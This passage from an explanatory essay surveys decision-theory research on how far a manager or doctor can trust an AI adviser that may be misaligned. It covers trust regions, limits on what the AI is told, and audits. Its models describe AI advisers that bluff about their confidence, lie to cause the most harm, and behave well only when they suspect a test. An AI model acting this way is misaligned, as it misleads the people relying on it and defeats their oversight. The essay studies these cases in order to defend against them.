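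If the manager thinks there is only a 10% chance that the adviser is honest and a 10% chance that it is able, she expects 26 easy tasks and about 37 bluffs. Following every high report would gain her 6.5 and lose her 16.8, a net loss of 10.3. If she understands this, she does all the work herself, which avoids the net loss but also gives up the 6.5 that an honest adviser would have earned her.

The figure of 68% is an average over the combinations of beliefs in the experiment, from 10% to 90% for both honesty and ability, and assumes that those beliefs are correct. It is not an estimate of how honest or able real advisers are. It also depends on several other assumptions:

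- The researchers measured only the first round. They assumed that every strategic adviser bluffs on all hard tasks in the second, where 66% of the trusting user's loss occurs.
- They applied the reports of a model in the able role to less able advisers too. When they tested a less able role in 20 cases, it bluffed 11 percentage points less, so the estimate is somewhat too high.
- They used the prompt that produced the least bluffing. The prompt that did the most damage would raise the loss to 85%.

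More capable advisers would reduce the loss but not remove it. If every adviser is strategic, a user who takes reports at face value is worse off with an adviser than without one when fewer than 64% of advisers are able. Even if all of them are able, she loses 36% of the possible gain.

Real people may be less trusting than one of the two modelled users in these calculations and less shrewd than the other. Chung and Harbaugh ran an experiment in which an expert recommended one of two actions and gained unless the client chose neither, like a salesperson whose customer might leave without buying. Clients who knew that the expert favoured one action only partially discounted a recommendation for it.

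### Checking outcomes

The manager could audit the tasks she keeps by having the adviser attempt some of them anyway. Arghal and colleagues do not model such audits, but their results imply that audits would do little to stop bluffing. When strategic advisers report high on every easy task, a low report always means a hard task. The adviser would then succeed in 15% of audits whether it was honest or strategic, able or less able, so the manager would learn nothing about the adviser. Audits would deter an adviser from reporting low on easy tasks, because it would succeed on 85% of them and reveal that it had understated its confidence.

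The model assumes that the manager never hands over a task just to learn from it, but trying out an adviser she distrusts can be useful. If she thinks the adviser has a 30% chance of being honest and a 50% chance of being able, she expects it to succeed after 56% of high reports, just short of the 60% she needs. She would lose 0.04 on average by trying it after a high report. If it succeeded, she would expect success after 64% of later high reports and could start using the adviser. The trial would be worth the loss if she had at least two more tasks to hand out, even if strategic advisers always bluffed.

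A longer record would expose bluffing more reliably than a single failure. An honest adviser succeeds after 85% of its high reports, and an able adviser that always reports high succeeds after 71%. Over ten high reports, the expected totals are 8.5 and 7.1 successes, a gap that could easily be chance. Over a hundred, they are 85 and 71, and chance is a less likely explanation. The manager can also learn from the reports alone, because an honest, able adviser would report high confidence on 20 tasks in a row only about 1% of the time. A strategic adviser that expected her to notice would have to report low on some tasks and give up those fees.

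Regular feedback may also make users more careful. Arghal and colleagues describe a pilot study with 180 participants (Doula and colleagues, 2026) in which giving users feedback after every item and scoring them with a scoring rule roughly halved their blind acceptance of wrong recommendations. The study kept the AI's way of reporting fixed, so it did not test whether an adviser would become more honest in response.

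The manager could change the adviser's incentive directly by making its payment depend on the outcome. Paying the fee of 0.1 only for success would not deter bluffing in the last round, because a bluff would still earn the fee 15% of the time. If the adviser also had to pay a fine for each failure, bluffing would lose it money on average once the fine exceeded 0.018. A fine above about 0.57 would also make the adviser turn down easy tasks.

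## How much to trust an adviser that may be misaligned

A fixed trust weight suits an adviser whose only fault is noise, because the correct weight is then the same for every report. It gives poor protection against an adviser with a bad motive. In an earlier example, a city manager saw a one in five chance that her adviser's figure was unrelated to the truth, so she moved 60% of the way from her prior of 100 to a report of 140. If she used that weight for every report, she would trust some reports too little and others too much. A report of 110 would move her to 106, when full belief would have moved her only to 107.5, so her caution gives her almost no protection. A report of 400 would move her to 280, but she should ignore it. Honest readings in that example have a standard deviation of 40 around her prior, so an honest adviser would practically never report 400.

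Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, work out a better rule. Their adviser reports its information truthfully with a known *alignment probability*, h. Otherwise it is misaligned and can send any message. For each rule she could use to respond to reports, the decision maker assumes that a misaligned adviser would do as much damage as the rule allows. She then picks the rule with the highest expected payoff under that assumption.

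### Trust regions

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to choosing a *trust region*, a set of beliefs the decision maker will accept from the adviser. She takes a report inside the region at face value and combines it with her own information by Bayes' rule. If a report falls outside, she treats it as the closest belief on the region's edge, meaning the one she would lose least by acting on if the report were true. When a question has only two answers, the region is a range of probabilities around her prior, and the closest belief is the nearer end of the range.

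Suppose the manager thinks a budget shortfall is 50% likely and sets aside money in proportion to the probability. An honest AI's estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. For a symmetric problem like this one, the lower edge of the region is

(√((1 − h)(1 + 2h)) − (1 − h)) / 2h

when h is above one half, and the upper edge is the same distance from 100%. With an alignment probability of 75%, she should trust reports between 36% and 64%. The table compares this rule with a fixed weight of 0.75, which would be right if misaligned reports were random numbers.

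| AI reports | Belief with a weight of 0.75 | Belief with the trust region |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 36% |
| 45% | 46% | 45% |
| 60% | 58% | 60% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% |
| 99% | 87% | 64% |

Hostile reports set the edges of the range in which the manager can take a figure at face value, because they dilute the extreme honest reports. In 200 cases, 150 reports are honest, and about 54 of those are above 64%, with an average of 82%. The other 50 come from a hostile adviser. In 25 of these, the adviser privately thinks a shortfall is unlikely, at 25% on average, and reports a high figure to do the most harm. That makes 79 high reports, and the average real estimate behind them is 64%, which is the upper edge. The manager can take moderate figures at face value because a hostile adviser does more damage by reporting an extreme one.

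The next table shows the expected squared error between the manager's belief and the AI's real estimate under different rules, in squared percentage points. The hostile AI always chooses its most damaging report.

| Rule | AI honest | AI hostile | 75% chance that it is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 833 | 833 | 833 |
| Weight of 0.25 | 469 | 1,615 | 755 |
| Weight of 0.75 | 52 | 4,115 | 1,068 |
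| Trust region | 312 | 1,726 | 666 |
| Full trust | 0 | 5,833 | 1,458 |

A weight of 0.75 is worse than ignoring the AI. The best fixed weight here is 0.25, but the trust region improves on ignoring the AI by more than twice as much.

The region widens as the alignment probability rises, to 24–76% at 90% and 8–92% at 99%. The region also depends on what an honest adviser would know. If an honest AI always knew for certain whether a shortfall was coming, a report of certainty would be less suspicious, and at an alignment probability of 75% the manager could let a report of 100% move her estimate to 75%.

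Dworczak and Smolin's main illustration is a doctor who decides whether to order more tests after examining a patient and seeing an AI's reading of an X-ray. Suppose she orders tests if illness is more likely than not, and the AI has a 75% chance of being aligned. If her examination alone suggests a 30% chance of illness and the AI reports 99%, taking the report at face value would raise her belief to 98%. Treating the report as 64% raises her belief only to 43%, so she doesn't test. If her examination had suggested 40%, the same report would raise her belief to 54% and she would test, so the AI can change her decision only when her own examination leaves the case close.

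If missing an illness is worse than running an unnecessary test, the range of reports the doctor accepts moves upwards, and she becomes more sceptical of low ones. When the probability of illness is high, she will test in most cases anyway, so a false report changes less.

The doctor's example assumes that, given the patient's true condition, her errors are independent of the AI's. This assumption would often fail in practice, because doctors may look at the same evidence as the AI, as the radiologists did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. A trust region calculated this way would therefore still overcount shared evidence.

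### Why one half is the threshold for two answers

When a question has two possible answers and the probability that the adviser is aligned is one half or less, the trust region shrinks to the prior, and the decision maker should ignore the adviser. An example is an AI that knows whether a shortfall is coming and answers yes or no.

A report is worthless if "yes" is equally likely whether or not a shortfall is coming. This happens when the answer is wrong half the time in each case. An honest AI is never wrong, so all the wrong answers must come from a hostile one. If the alignment probability is 40%, a hostile AI can make the report worthless by lying five times out of six, because 60% of five sixths is one half. Lying every time would be a mistake, since the manager could then do better by believing the opposite of what she heard. If the alignment probability is 75%, even constant lying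 makes only a quarter of the answers wrong, so the report keeps some value. This argument does not depend on the manager's prior. Dworczak and Smolin show that the threshold for the alignment probability is still one half if an honest adviser is itself uncertain.

A fixed positive weight can do better than ignoring the AI only if the AI is more likely to be aligned than that. In the shortfall example, the probability of alignment must be above 60%.

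The more possible answers there are, the harder it is for a hostile adviser to make an honest one's reports useless. Suppose one of four equally likely grant programmes will run out of money, and the manager can top up only one. Without advice, she has a 25% chance of choosing the right one. If she follows the AI, her chance is at least h, the probability that the AI is honest, so the AI is worth consulting whenever h is above 25%. To make the reports worthless, a hostile AI would have to ensure that each programme is named as often when it is the wrong answer as when it is the right one. Honest reports alone name the right programme with probability h, so all four programmes would each have to be named with probability at least h. Those probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so this is possible only if h is 25% or less.

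The threshold depends on the kind of information the adviser has, but it always lies between 1/N and one half, where N is the number of possible states. Having more states doesn't always lower it. The threshold stays at one half if every belief an honest adviser might hold has an equally likely opposite, because a hostile adviser can then cancel honest reports by sending the opposite ones.

The choices available to the decision maker matter as well. When she has only two options and no information of her own, the best policy is nearly always to trust every report or none. Suppose hiring an extra reviewer is right in 60 rounds out of 100, and each hire gains one point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. If the manager always hires, she scores 20. If she follows an AI that knows the answer, she scores 60 when it is honest and −40 when it is hostile. Following it is better on average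 if

60h − 40(1 − h) > 20

which means an alignment probability above 60%. If hiring were right in 90 rounds out of 100, she would need more than 90%, because her default is already so good. Moderating the report would not help her. Any belief still leads her either to hire or not to hire, so she has no cautious middle course to take.

### Choosing what the AI may know

A decision maker can also limit an untrusted adviser by controlling what it learns. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a hospital that must choose which facts about its patients to give an AI. The AI's goal is either to help the hospital or to hurt it.

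In their example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if they need it and −1 if they don't, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital knows the overall rate but not who needs treatment, so without the AI it treats nobody. It can reveal an attribute, such as a pattern in the patient's heartbeat, and ask the AI what share of patients with and without that attribute need treatment. It then treats any group in which, according to the AI, at least half need treatment. The AI can lie, but its figures for the two groups have to be consistent with the known overall rate of 40%.

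Suppose the attribute marks 40 patients out of 100. In the best case, those 40 are exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reveals this, and the hospital gains 40. In the worst case, the same 40 need treatment, but the AI claims that none of them do and that two thirds of the other 60 do. This claim matches the records because it also implies that 40 patients need treatment. The hospital then treats the other 60, none of whom need it, and loses 60.

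If the attribute marks only 19 patients, that lie no longer works. To get the other 81 treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them (40.5) need treatment. The hospital knows that only 40 patients do, so the AI can affect treatment only for the 19 marked patients.

| Patients marked by the attribute | Best case | Worst case | Best choice when the chance of alignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
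| 40 | +40 | −60 | above about two thirds |
| 19 | +19 | −19 | between one half and about two thirds |
| None | 0 | 0 | below one half |

If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the AI can never get the unmarked majority treated, so the hospital switches directly from revealing the most useful attribute to revealing nothing, again at one half.

This threshold can fall if the hospital knows a limit on how far an attribute can mislead it. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the hospital finds an attribute that marks 16 patients in 100. It knows only that at least 16% of them need treatment. At best all 16 do, and it gains 16. At worst about 2.6 do, and it loses about 11. Even at an alignment probability of one half, the hospital gains on average from using the AI. By Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, a hospital that could choose such limits freely would gain from the AI at any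 alignment probability above about 29%. As in this example, the best facts to reveal can prove that a patient needs treatment but not that a patient doesn't. However, knowing such limits requires the hospital to know a lot about an attribute whose link to the illness is supposed to be uncertain.

In an April 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Liang also let the hospital set the treatment rate for each group of patients. A limit of 40 treatments, for example, would have stopped the AI from getting the other 60 patients treated. If the hospital places no limits on how informative the facts may be, every improvement in the best case brings an equal loss in the worst case. In their June 2026 revision, they add that a hospital willing to accept more risk should delegate decisions about patients with more uncertain outcomes before those about patients with more certain outcomes.

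The two models differ in what the decision maker is uncertain about. Dworczak and Smolin's decision maker knows how informative an honest adviser would be and doubts only whether the adviser is honest. She limits her response to the advice, and she should never tell the adviser what she privately knows. Fudenberg and Liang's hospital doesn't know whether the facts it reveals predict anything. It acts on any report that fits its records, so it protects itself through its choice of what to reveal. Fudenberg and Liang's best case assumes both that the AI is honest and that the facts turn out to be as useful as possible, and their worst case combines a hostile AI with bad luck. The weight between the two cases is therefore a probability of alignment only for someone who thinks luck and honesty go together.

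### How well the worst case fits real advisers

Both models assume an adviser is either perfectly honest or maximally harmful. An AI with a commercial or political slant is neither, and a rule designed for sabotage can discard useful information in the AI's reports. Suppose the shortfall AI always reports ten percentage points more than it believes, capped at 100%. A manager who believed it completely would have an expected squared error of about 93, compared with 340 if she used the trust region of 36–64%. If she knew the size of the bias, she could subtract it.

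Dworczak and Smolin reply that the worst case is assumed because a decision maker can't rule out any output from a misaligned AI system, not because AI systems are believed to intend harm. This defence works well for a new system whose failures nobody has studied, but less well for one with a long record of bias in the same direction.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI with a political tilt. In its model, better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice, and the distortion matters most when a person's political preferences and prior beliefs point in different directions. The paper also shows that researchers who can't change the facts can still measure how the AI responds to them, by independently varying the preferences and beliefs a user states and comparing the answers. A decision maker who has this measurement has less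 need to assume the worst about the adviser.

Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work. They note that one step of their proof, which shows that attributes with just two values are enough, would fail if the AI could also be partly aligned.

The alignment probability is another weak point, since few people could say whether their AI is 60% or 90% likely to be aligned. The trust region of 36–64% is designed for a probability of 75%. If the real figure is below about 63% and a hostile AI would do as much harm as it can, a manager would do better to ignore the adviser than to use this region. One response is to treat the number as a measure of caution. This is closer to the rule that inspired Dworczak and Smolin's approach, in which Hurwicz (1951) weighs the best outcome against the worst. But the threshold of one half then describes the decision maker's attitude to risk rather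 than how reliable the AI must be.

Testing could provide better evidence. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) consider an AI that cannot tell whether a task is real or a test and doesn't remember earlier tasks perfectly. According to Fudenberg and Liang's summary, with enough tests a misaligned AI either reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection, and the person in charge does as well as if alignment were not in doubt. The method depends on keeping the AI unsure which tasks are real.

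Caution also reduces the value of advice from a good adviser. In the shortfall example, when the probability of alignment is 75%, 72% of an honest AI's reports fall outside the trust region, and the manager loses over a third of the advice's potential value. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that an organisation could send extreme recommendations for extra tests, a second reading or human approval instead of merely toning them down. This would recover some of the lost information but require more work.

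Simulations show a similar loss when advisers are unreliable but not engaged in sabotage. In *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (2022), software agents received suggestions from an adviser that was random part of the time. An agent that followed every suggestion did badly as the randomness increased. Lowering a fixed trust setting made agents more robust but worsened their performance. Agents that weighed each suggestion against what they already believed did well even with high trust settings. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) finds that a learner who fully trusts an expert still reaches the truth if the expert only sometimes picks the wrong action, though it takes longer.

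*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) uses expected value instead of the worst case to judge when to hand decisions to an AI. It concludes that trusting an AI with any problem at all requires almost perfectly aligned values and complete trust in its beliefs. But handing over a particular kind of decision can be worthwhile even if the AI is significantly misaligned, because it may be more accurate or have better options open to it. The forecasting system that wanted ten applications too many is an example, since the manager's decisions were much more accurate than if she had ignored it.
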